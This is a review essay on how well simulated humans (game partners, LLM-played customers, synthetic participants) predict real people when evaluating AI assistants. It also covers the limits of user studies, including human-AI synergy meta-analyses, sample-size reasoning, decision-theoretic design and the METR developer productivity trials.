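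Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a neural network on each set to predict what a person would do in a given situation, a method known as behavior cloning. The AI trained with one of these simulated humans and was tested with the other, so it could not score well just by learning its training partner's quirks. The two models could still share faults that came from the method. For example, cloned players tended to get stuck, and a hand-written rule had to make them take a different action.

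The main alternative was self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play agents scored very well with their copies but much worse with the simulated human. They had learned to expect a partner with the same efficient routine, and when the partner did something else, the two got in each other's way. Agents that had trained with the first human model did much better with the second.

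In a user study with 60 people, the agents trained with a human model again beat the self-play agents, but by less than in simulation. One likely reason is that people can learn to work around a rigid partner, which the cloned player used in simulation can't do because its behavior is fixed.

In another of their experiments, an agent that planned its moves around a human model had an advantage only when its partner was that exact model, and no designer has an exact model of a real person.

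Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no recordings of human play. They trained many self-play agents separately and kept copies of each from different stages of training. The early copies play clumsily, somewhat like novices. A new agent then learned to cooperate with the whole collection. It scored higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a model that imitates human play, both with unfamiliar AI partners and in a study with 114 people. The participants also preferred it.

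Variety in the training partners therefore mattered more than resemblance to recorded people, at least in Overcooked. Most players disliked the Hanabi partner that Siu and colleagues tested, which had also trained without human data. But Hanabi depends on shared conventions, whereas an Overcooked player can watch a partner and adjust. Artificial partners may be good enough for games like Overcooked but not for games like Hanabi, and in both cases researchers had to run a study with people to find out.

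### Language models as customers

In τ-bench, a widely used test of conversational assistants, a language model plays a shop or airline customer with a goal, such as returning an item. The AI agent has to achieve that goal by changing database records while following company policy, and an automatic check compares the final records with the correct ones.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had the same agent serve 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose language models played the customer, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest one.

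One task shows why. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postal code. The person typed those and nothing else, and later said they weren't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and put the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The same differences appear in the totals:

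| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The figures are approximate because they come from matching words and phrases. For example, a message containing "instead" may count as a change of approach even if nothing went wrong.

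To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues turned each such rate into a score:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate for people. GPT-4o scores about 67 for uncertainty and about 7 for short messages. Their User-Sim Index averages six components. Four cover behavior, one covers how closely the simulated customer's opinion of the agent matches people's, and one covers the agent's success rate. One group of people compared with the others scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models were not reliably better.

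The index is misleading for someone who only wants to predict success rates. Its success component groups tasks by difficulty and averages the absolute gap between simulated and real success rates across the groups. The average gap between two groups of people was 8.1 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was only slightly larger, at 9.6 points, even though its conversational style was among the least human of the leading models. GPT-5.1 had a higher index than GPT-4o but a gap of 17.2 points. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rate, or sound like one and get the rate wrong.

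Simulated customers were poor judges of the experience. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55 percent of the scale's length. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They may have been wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record.

The participants, like the language models, were playing customers, and people with real refunds at stake might be less patient. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which someone had played the customer badly. One of the researchers labeled 51 conversations to check the filter, which rejected 6 of the 40 labeled good. The filter may remove some ordinary human confusion, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one.

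Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more realistically, by revealing information gradually, sounding unsure and showing frustration, did not close the gap. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But it overdid the uncertainty, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

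### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on the shop tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 percent, and gave each participant four of these 18 tasks.

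This choice of tasks fixed the average simulated success rate at 50 percent. The average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2 percent, because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time.

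Luck may explain part of the first error, because five runs give only a rough estimate. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time in the long run still has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row. If every long-run rate were equally likely beforehand, the expected rate for a task with five failures would be 14 percent, and luck would account for a little under half of the 30.8 points. The same calculation gives 57 percent for a task with three successes in five runs, so luck would explain little of the fall from 60 to 39 percent. Running the simulated customer again on the same 18 tasks would help separate luck from real error.

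The simulated customer also matched some groups of people better than others. Among Americans, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second, a difference that remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. With young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent succeeded between 43.5 and 46.2 percent of the time, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

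The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 percent of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people, usually because the customer misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out requests and might never find out how badly it copes with confused customers.

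Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and give the wrong success rates. They seem to disagree about the direction of the error, since Zhou and colleagues report inflated rates and Seshadri and colleagues report errors both ways. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues took equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level, which gives the hardest tasks more weight than they have in the full test. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded with the simulated customer about 68 percent of the time, so the total depends more on easy and moderate tasks, where the simulation overestimates the agent's success. The overall rates in Zhou and colleagues' larger study could therefore hide underestimates on hard tasks, and its measure of error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

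The agents, the participants and the models playing the customer also differed. The choice of customer model affects the result even when everything else stays the same. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. A success rate that a paper reports from one simulated customer could therefore have been quite different with another.

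### Training with a simulated user

An unrealistic simulated human can do more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant learns to suit it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this by training several assistants from the same small language model, varying only the simulated user each practiced with. After each practice conversation, two other models scored how well the assistant had served the user's goal, which the assistant was never shown.

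Three of the simulated users were a language model prompted to play a person. The first had only that instruction, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third was given a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was the same model further trained on the human messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants with each simulated user, including ones they had not trained with. Two of the tests gave these scores out of 100:

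| Assistant's training partner | Tested with the basic role-player | Tested with the user trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with a real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with a personality | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| User trained on real conversations | 88.7 | 82.5 |

In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from it for at least five turns. People chose the assistant trained with the basic role-player over the starting model 50.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user over the starting model 58.1 percent of the time, and over the assistant trained with the basic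 role-player 57.3 percent of the time.

Training with the basic role-player improved the assistant by 20 points when the same role-player was used to evaluate it, but the participants saw no improvement. A paper that trained and tested its assistant with only this simulated user would have reported a large gain, and the problem would not have shown up until a user study.

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-player's narrow range of behavior. Its messages are so predictable that the assistant trains on only a small part of what real users do. This agrees with Strouse and colleagues' findings, where clumsy, half-trained partners exposed the agent to a wider range of behavior. Using a larger, stronger model for the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant, but a larger model did help when the simulated user had learned from real conversations.

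This finding seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' results. They tested four small models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people, and all four had lower indexes than the leading general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues think the small models had trouble following the detailed instructions for each customer. A model simulating a writer who wants help with a blog post has far fewer instructions to follow. Training on real conversations may therefore work best when those conversations resemble the task, and nobody has shown that such training would produce a better customer-service agent.

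The user study covered three small assistants and only writing tasks. It did not test the assistant trained with personalities. On WildBench, where language models judge responses to 1,024 real requests, that assistant beat the starting model 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent for the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user, so it might have done fairly well with people too.

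### When wrong scores give the right order

Researchers often want to know which of two assistants is better, and tests with a simulated human can rank them correctly even if all the scores are wrong. For example, if assistant A succeeds with 60 percent of real people and assistant B with 50 percent, a simulation that puts those rates at 80 and 70 percent still ranks A first.

| | With people | Simulator adds 14 points to both | Simulator adds 5 to A and 20 to B |
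|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 74% | 65% |
| Assistant B | 50% | 64% | 70% |

Equal inflation leaves A ahead by the same 10 points, however large the inflation is. Unequal inflation puts B ahead. In general, the order survives as long as

(inflation of B) − (inflation of A) < (A's true lead over B)

A large true lead is therefore safer than a small one. The size of the inflation matters only if it differs between the assistants.

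In Suh and colleagues' table, the ranking of two assistants depends on which simulated user tests them. The basic role-player gives the assistant that trained with it 88.5 and the one that trained with personalities 87.6. The user trained on real conversations gives them 72.9 and 80.3. If we treat that user as the closest to a real person, the role-player inflates the first assistant's score by 15.6 points and the second's by 7.3. This difference of 8.3 points exceeds the second assistant's 7.4-point lead with the more realistic user, so the order reverses. The more inflated score belongs to the assistant tested by the same simulator it trained with, as happens in any paper that uses a single simulated human for both training and testing.

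Response times can have the same effect. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates tasks in which an assistant watches someone cook, tidy an apartment or change phone settings, and offers advice. When every assistant had the same short delay, the simulated cook finished 60.9 percent of tasks in time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 40.7 percent with Meta's Muse Glimmer. When the cook kept working while each model took its actual time to answer, the figures were 33.1 and 42.7 percent. Using the same delay for both had inflated the score of Gemini, the slower model, by 27.8 points and lowered Muse Glimmer's by 2 points.

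In the same project's cooking game, 45 participants each worked with three unnamed assistants and ranked them. The researchers' measure of interaction quality, which relies on two language models as judges, matched the participants' rankings on 78.5 percent of the pairs of assistants, or about 106 of 135, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is one of the more encouraging comparisons with people, but it is stronger evidence that the scoring method works than that the simulated cook behaves like a person.

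Zheng and colleagues report mixed results from comparing simulated cooks with people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated cooks closely matched people in how requests for guidance varied with tolerance for interruption (0.98) and how disagreement varied with trust in AI (0.88). They scored 0.05 on how often they spoke, because they talked to the assistant far more than people did. An assistant that handles constant conversation badly would therefore look worse in simulation than it would with people, and one that needs to be told everything would look better.

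The direct evidence that simulated humans rank assistants as people do comes from a few comparisons. Simulation picked the right winner in both Overcooked studies and for AssistanceZero, whose lead in simulation was large. WildBench and the user study also ranked Suh and colleagues' three assistants in the same order. But each comparison covers only a handful of systems, most of them far apart, and systems that are close in performance are the hardest to rank by simulation. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators, but their study doesn't add to this evidence because people interacted with only one agent. When they repeated part of the simulated test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the simulators ranked in much the same order, but this doesn't show whether simulators would rank two agents as people do.

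To check whether simulated humans predict real ones, researchers can compare many agents in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Two agents are enough to start with, and the test would be more informative if they scored close together in simulation.

### Replacing the participants altogether

Some researchers hope to simulate the user study as well. In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025), Xuan, Wu and colleagues repeated ten published studies of assistants, using GPT-4o to play both the assistant and the participants. Each simulated participant had a personality, a home and a daily schedule. The original studies had between 12 and 58 people each and covered questions such as when a smart speaker may interrupt someone. Xuan and colleagues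 report that they reproduced the studies' core conclusions.

Xuan and colleagues' main measure makes it hard to tell how well simulated humans predict real ones. GPT-4o summarized the original answer and the simulated answer to each of 25 research questions, and another program scored how similar the two summaries were in meaning. Such scores depend heavily on topic, so two answers can score as similar even when they disagree. For example, "people accepted interruptions while cooking" and "people rejected interruptions while cooking" differ by one word but support opposite designs. Xuan and colleagues also compared patterns in the conversations with the published findings, which is a better test where the original papers give enough detail.

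The ten papers may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Xuan and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving the model only general findings when it wrote the summaries, but the model playing the participants could still have drawn on what it learned in training. A convincing replication would use the model to predict the results of studies that haven't been published yet.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give a general argument against relying on such matches. They discuss behavioral research that uses language models as participants. In a common procedure called "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in some known cases, then use the model alone for new ones. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploration, but not for establishing an effect.

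The procedure is reliable only if two conditions hold. First, the model's training data must not include the test cases or others like them, because a model that has memorized the answers will look more accurate than it is on new cases. Outsiders usually can't check this, since the developers of the largest models seldom release their training data. Only one of 53 studies in a review they cite had compared the model's predictions with people's on new scenarios.

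The second is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 50 of 100 people succeed working alone and 50 of another 100 succeed with an assistant, the assistant makes no difference to the success rate. A simulator could predict 95 people correctly in each group but mistake five successes for failures in the first group and five failures for successes in the second. Its errors would cancel overall, but it would predict 45 successes without the assistant and 55 with it, a 10-point benefit that doesn't exist.

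Language models seem to make errors of this kind. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues of models' results with those of 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant with people. A simulated test that nearly always finds an effect is weak evidence for any particular effect. In assistance research, the simulated customers' cooperativeness would be a similar problem if it helped some assistants more than others.

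The alternative they favor for firm conclusions is statistical calibration, which combines a small sample of people with a large number of simulated answers. For an average, such as a success rate, one version is

estimate = H − λ(S₁ − S₂)

The estimate is H + λ(S₂ − S₁), where H is the average for the people tested, S₁ is the simulator's average for the same cases, and S₂ is its average for a much larger set of cases drawn from the same population. Suppose 50 percent of the people succeed, and the simulator predicts 64 percent for their cases but 60 percent for the larger set. Both predictions may be far too high, but the difference between them suggests that the people happened to get slightly easy cases. With λ at 1, the estimate falls to 46 percent. If the simulator overestimates success by the same amount on every case, the error cancels when S₁ is subtracted from S₂. The researcher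 chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulator carries no information, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human data.

So far, calibration has only modestly reduced the number of human responses needed. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and together they were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. The method also needs enough people to measure the simulator's error, and that many may be enough to answer the question without the simulator. If the method were used to test an assistant, the people in the sample would have to use that assistant, so calibration could make a user study somewhat smaller but couldn't replace it.

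Hullman and colleagues see a different use for simulated humans in "simulate-then-validate", where researchers try many designs on a simulator and test only the promising ones with people. Theory-first researchers do something similar with algorithms. This approach avoids the strict conditions because the final evidence comes from people, but a poor simulator can still screen out the best design. In one set of experiments they describe, simulation predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. They expect a simulator's rankings to be coarser than they appear, and suggest that laboratories publish simulated predictions alongside human results so that others can learn how coarse the rankings are in each field.

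## What user studies establish, and where they fail

Researchers who compare simulated humans with real ones treat the results from real people as correct. This is reasonable only if the user study had enough participants, a suitable task and the right comparison. Many published user studies lack at least one of these, so their results can be misleading too.

### Augmentation without synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (no synergy).

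Few of those systems used generative AI. In October 2026, the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear.

| Average effect (g), with 95% confidence interval | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
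|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the pattern more credible.

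The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because in both reviews more than 90 percent of the variation between effect sizes reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Both reviews may also overestimate the benefit over people alone. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits in both, which can happen when small studies that find no benefit go unpublished. Neither review found significant signs of this bias in its estimate of synergy.

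The update is also vulnerable to errors by the agents, which could affect every later step. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on another company's model check 30 more. That agent found no incorrect averages, spreads or sample sizes, but with only 30 papers, this result is still compatible with errors in almost 10 percent of all the papers. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and ask for larger, independent audits.

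### How the baseline changes the verdict

The 2024 review describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that leads to opposite conclusions under the two comparisons. Participants either classified photographs of birds or looked for fake hotel reviews. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
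| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over the person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

The AI seems more useful for hotel reviews than for birds when the comparison is with people working alone. But only on the bird task do people and the AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone, and a travel website that wanted accurate decisions about reviews should let the AI make them.

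Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. This would explain why, across the 2024 review, a person and an AI working together beat either one alone when the person was better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). But few of the experiments tested this explanation directly, and the people and tasks differed in many other ways.

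Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people can improve simply by always following advice from a system more accurate than they are. Researchers who don't test the AI alone therefore can't tell whether the person contributed anything. In the 2026 update, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 percent, came with a measurement of the AI alone. These experiments may differ from the rest, so the figures of 0.53 and −0.35 don't describe the same set of systems.

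The synergy figure may be slightly too low when the two partners are close in ability. Researchers choose the better partner by measured score, and the partner with the luckier sample is more likely to score higher. This raises the baseline the pair has to beat.

For many assistance algorithms, augmentation is the more important result. Vaccaro and colleagues accept it as the right measure when law, ethics or safety requires a person to stay in charge. In other cases, such as the house-building game, the AI can't do the task alone because only the person has the plan. The 2024 review excluded tasks that one partner couldn't attempt alone.

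The review's tasks also limit what it shows about assistance. About 85 percent of its effect sizes came from choices among fixed options, and in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. These systems resemble the loan adviser that Bansal and colleagues modeled much more than a robot arm or a partner in a game. Results were better when participants created something, such as a text or an image, with an average synergy that was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

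### Whether participants had a chance to learn

A person who has just met an AI system doesn't know when to trust it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined how much opportunity participants had to learn this in the 74 papers from the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included a condition where participants were told the right answer after each case, and none compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't.

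Synergy was somewhat higher with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger in experiments where the AI explained its advice. In these, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 21 for this effect of feedback, which means the odds that it exists are 21 times what they were before seeing the data. They found no such effect when the AI gave no explanations.

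Feedback may let people learn when the AI's explanations accompany good advice. Without it, an explanation may only make the advice more persuasive. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned over time to follow the better-performing AI, provided they received informative signals.

This is a good reason to run longer experiments, but it doesn't show that learning would turn the average loss into a gain. The 0.30 figure is based on 24 effect sizes and has a 95 percent interval of −0.18 to 0.48. The papers with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for each of the 2024 review's other factors. They call for experiments that assign feedback to only some participants.

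Such feedback also isn't always available outside the laboratory. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. An experiment without feedback might predict that radiologist's performance fairly well but underestimate how well people could work with the AI if they had feedback. Someone using an assistant that moves a robot arm gets feedback immediately, because they can see whether the cup arrived.

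### How many people a study needs

The rule of thumb that a study needs about 16 / g² people per group comes from a short calculation. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people each, one with the assistant and one without. Let d be the true effect size, which g estimates. The observed effect size has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of about √(2/n).

For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

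d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 16 in the rule of thumb is this 15.7 rounded up.

| True effect (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.35, the size of the average synergy loss in the 2026 update | about 128 |
| 0.53, the average augmentation in the 2026 update | 56 |
| 1.25 | 10 |

A study with ten people in each group can therefore reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the average effect. The exact threshold is slightly higher because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from their small sample.

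If the true effect were 0.53, a study of this size would find a significant benefit only about one time in five. The observed difference has to be at least about 0.9 to count as significant, so any significant benefit would be exaggerated by chance. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these exaggerated ones. This could be one reason smaller experiments reported larger benefits in both reviews.

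When each person tries every condition, researchers can subtract one of a person's scores from the other, so differences in skill between people add less noise. The total number of people needed is then about

15.7 × (1 − r) / d²

where r is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. If r is 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.53 takes 28 people in total, compared with 112 in two separate groups. Even if r is zero, this design needs only half as many people, because each person provides two measurements. By the same calculation, the 16 participants who tested AssistanceZero were enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.7 or more.

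Testing each person both with and without the assistant requires fewer participants, but the first condition can affect results in the second. Someone who has watched an assistant solve a puzzle may later solve a similar one alone, which makes the assistant look less useful than it was. Researchers can vary the order so that ordinary practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally, but this doesn't fully solve the problem if people learn more with the assistant than alone. In that case, separate groups are safer, even though they require more participants.

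Giving each person more tasks reduces noise, but it can't replace recruiting a wider range of people. A hundred trials by five students can measure those students' performance precisely but give little evidence about how other people would perform.

### Tasks and ratings that point the wrong way

Adding participants doesn't help if the task or the measurement is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested two common shortcuts in research on AI explanations: replacing the real task with a simpler one and asking people which system they prefer.

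Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. As explanations, one version showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized.

In the first experiment, 183 people did a substitute task in which they saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Each person saw one kind of explanation for half the meals and the other kind for the rest. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation in turn, while the others received advice alone or no help.

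| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanations by example | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred lists of ingredients | 38% | 63% |

A designer who relied on the substitute task would have chosen the version that most people liked less on the real task. Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the advice.

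Preferences on the real task were also misleading. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the correct answer 63 percent of the time with examples and 48 percent with lists of ingredients, yet they trusted the lists more and found them more helpful. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. The version they preferred was therefore worse mainly at helping them catch the AI's mistakes.

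The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, the participants were online workers who spent about ten minutes on an unimportant task, and people with more at stake might study explanations more carefully. A smaller study suggests that attention can easily change the result. When 11 people had to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the examples, as in the substitute task. Thinking aloud is a standard method for testing software, but here it may have changed the behavior the researchers wanted to observe.

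The same experiment is another case of augmentation without synergy. People were right 46 percent of the time alone and 72 percent with the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time.

User opinions are the right evidence for some claims, such as which Hanabi partner people prefer. But when a paper claims that people perform better, ratings can't replace measurements of their performance.

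### Decisions without a defined best answer

Researchers often conclude from user studies that people trust AI too much or too little. To support that conclusion, they need to know what a sensible person would have done with the same information. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI advice. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. The paper came out at a conference in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

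One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights after a program predicts which will be late. The program is right 80 percent of the time. Participants who see explanations follow its wrong predictions more often. The researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, although they never told participants how often flights are late.

A simplified version of the example shows why this matters. Suppose the program correctly identifies 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones, and it predicts that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right. If only one in ten is late, the chance that this flight will be late is

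(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, people should avoid the flight in the first case and book it in the second. A participant who doesn't know which case applies can't work out the right choice, so the researchers have no standard for judging whether the participant's choice was over-reliance.

Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them. Under another scoring rule in the paper, booking a flight that turns out to be delayed is the worst mistake, and people should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36 percent. At a 40 percent chance, they should book under the equal-cost rule but refuse under this one. Participants who have to guess the rule may disagree without anyone making an error.

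The score should also depend on the information available. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain has made a reasonable choice even if the day stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating how well a perfectly rational participant would do before recruiting real ones. In the case where one flight in ten is late, a rational person without the program books every flight and is right 90 percent of the time. With the program, the best policy is still to book every flight, because most flights it predicts will be late are on time. The advice therefore can't improve a rational person's accuracy, and no user study, however large, could show a benefit from using it well. If half of flights are late, the advice can raise accuracy from 50 to 80 percent, so a study could detect a benefit. This calculation takes a few minutes and needs no participants,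 so it is a good example of theory improving a user study.

The criticism applies most directly to claims that people are biased or irrational. If participants earn more points with one assistant than with another, the difference can be real even if nobody has calculated the best possible score. A vague task would still add noise, because people may be trying to achieve different things. Assigning a precise goal, such as building a house from a blueprint, avoids much of this noise.

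### The gap between felt and measured benefit

In software development, people's impressions of whether an AI system helped them have contradicted its measured effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools, with equal probability.

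| Change in completion time when AI was allowed | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these figures, a task that took two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developers' own estimate implied 1 hour 36 minutes. A survey of the same developers would have shown a substantial benefit, although the trial measured a slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so its size is uncertain.

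Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI. Other field experiments had counted lines of code or completed changes and found increases of 14 to 51 percent. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, since AI may write longer code or developers may split the same work into smaller pieces. Laboratory experiments had also found large gains, but on artificial tasks. In one, developers using AI finished a very basic web server 56 percent faster. Such programs are probably common in the AI's training data and are unlike most professional work.

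The trial has its own weaknesses. Developers knew when they were using AI, and they reported their own working times, although the researchers recorded screens and examined 143 hours of footage. Only 44 percent of the developers had used the main AI editor before. The trial tested only experts working on code they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI fails to help in other settings.

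Later estimates have the same problem with self-report. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. The survey concerned value rather than speed, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but METR has doubts about the size of the reported gains.

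### When participants refuse the control condition

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) now considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps, mainly because many developers didn't want to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

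A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25 percent. If the developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI helps, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, so the trial would measure a saving of about 8 percent.

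The ten developers who had returned from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Participants earned $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have worsened the selection bias. Some also worked on other tasks while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

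Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from withholding individual tasks. But more people might then refuse to join, and the results would be less precise because the study could no longer compare the same developer's work with and without AI. METR is also considering fixed tasks, higher pay and shorter experiments. Each makes it easier to keep a control group but moves the study further from ordinary work.

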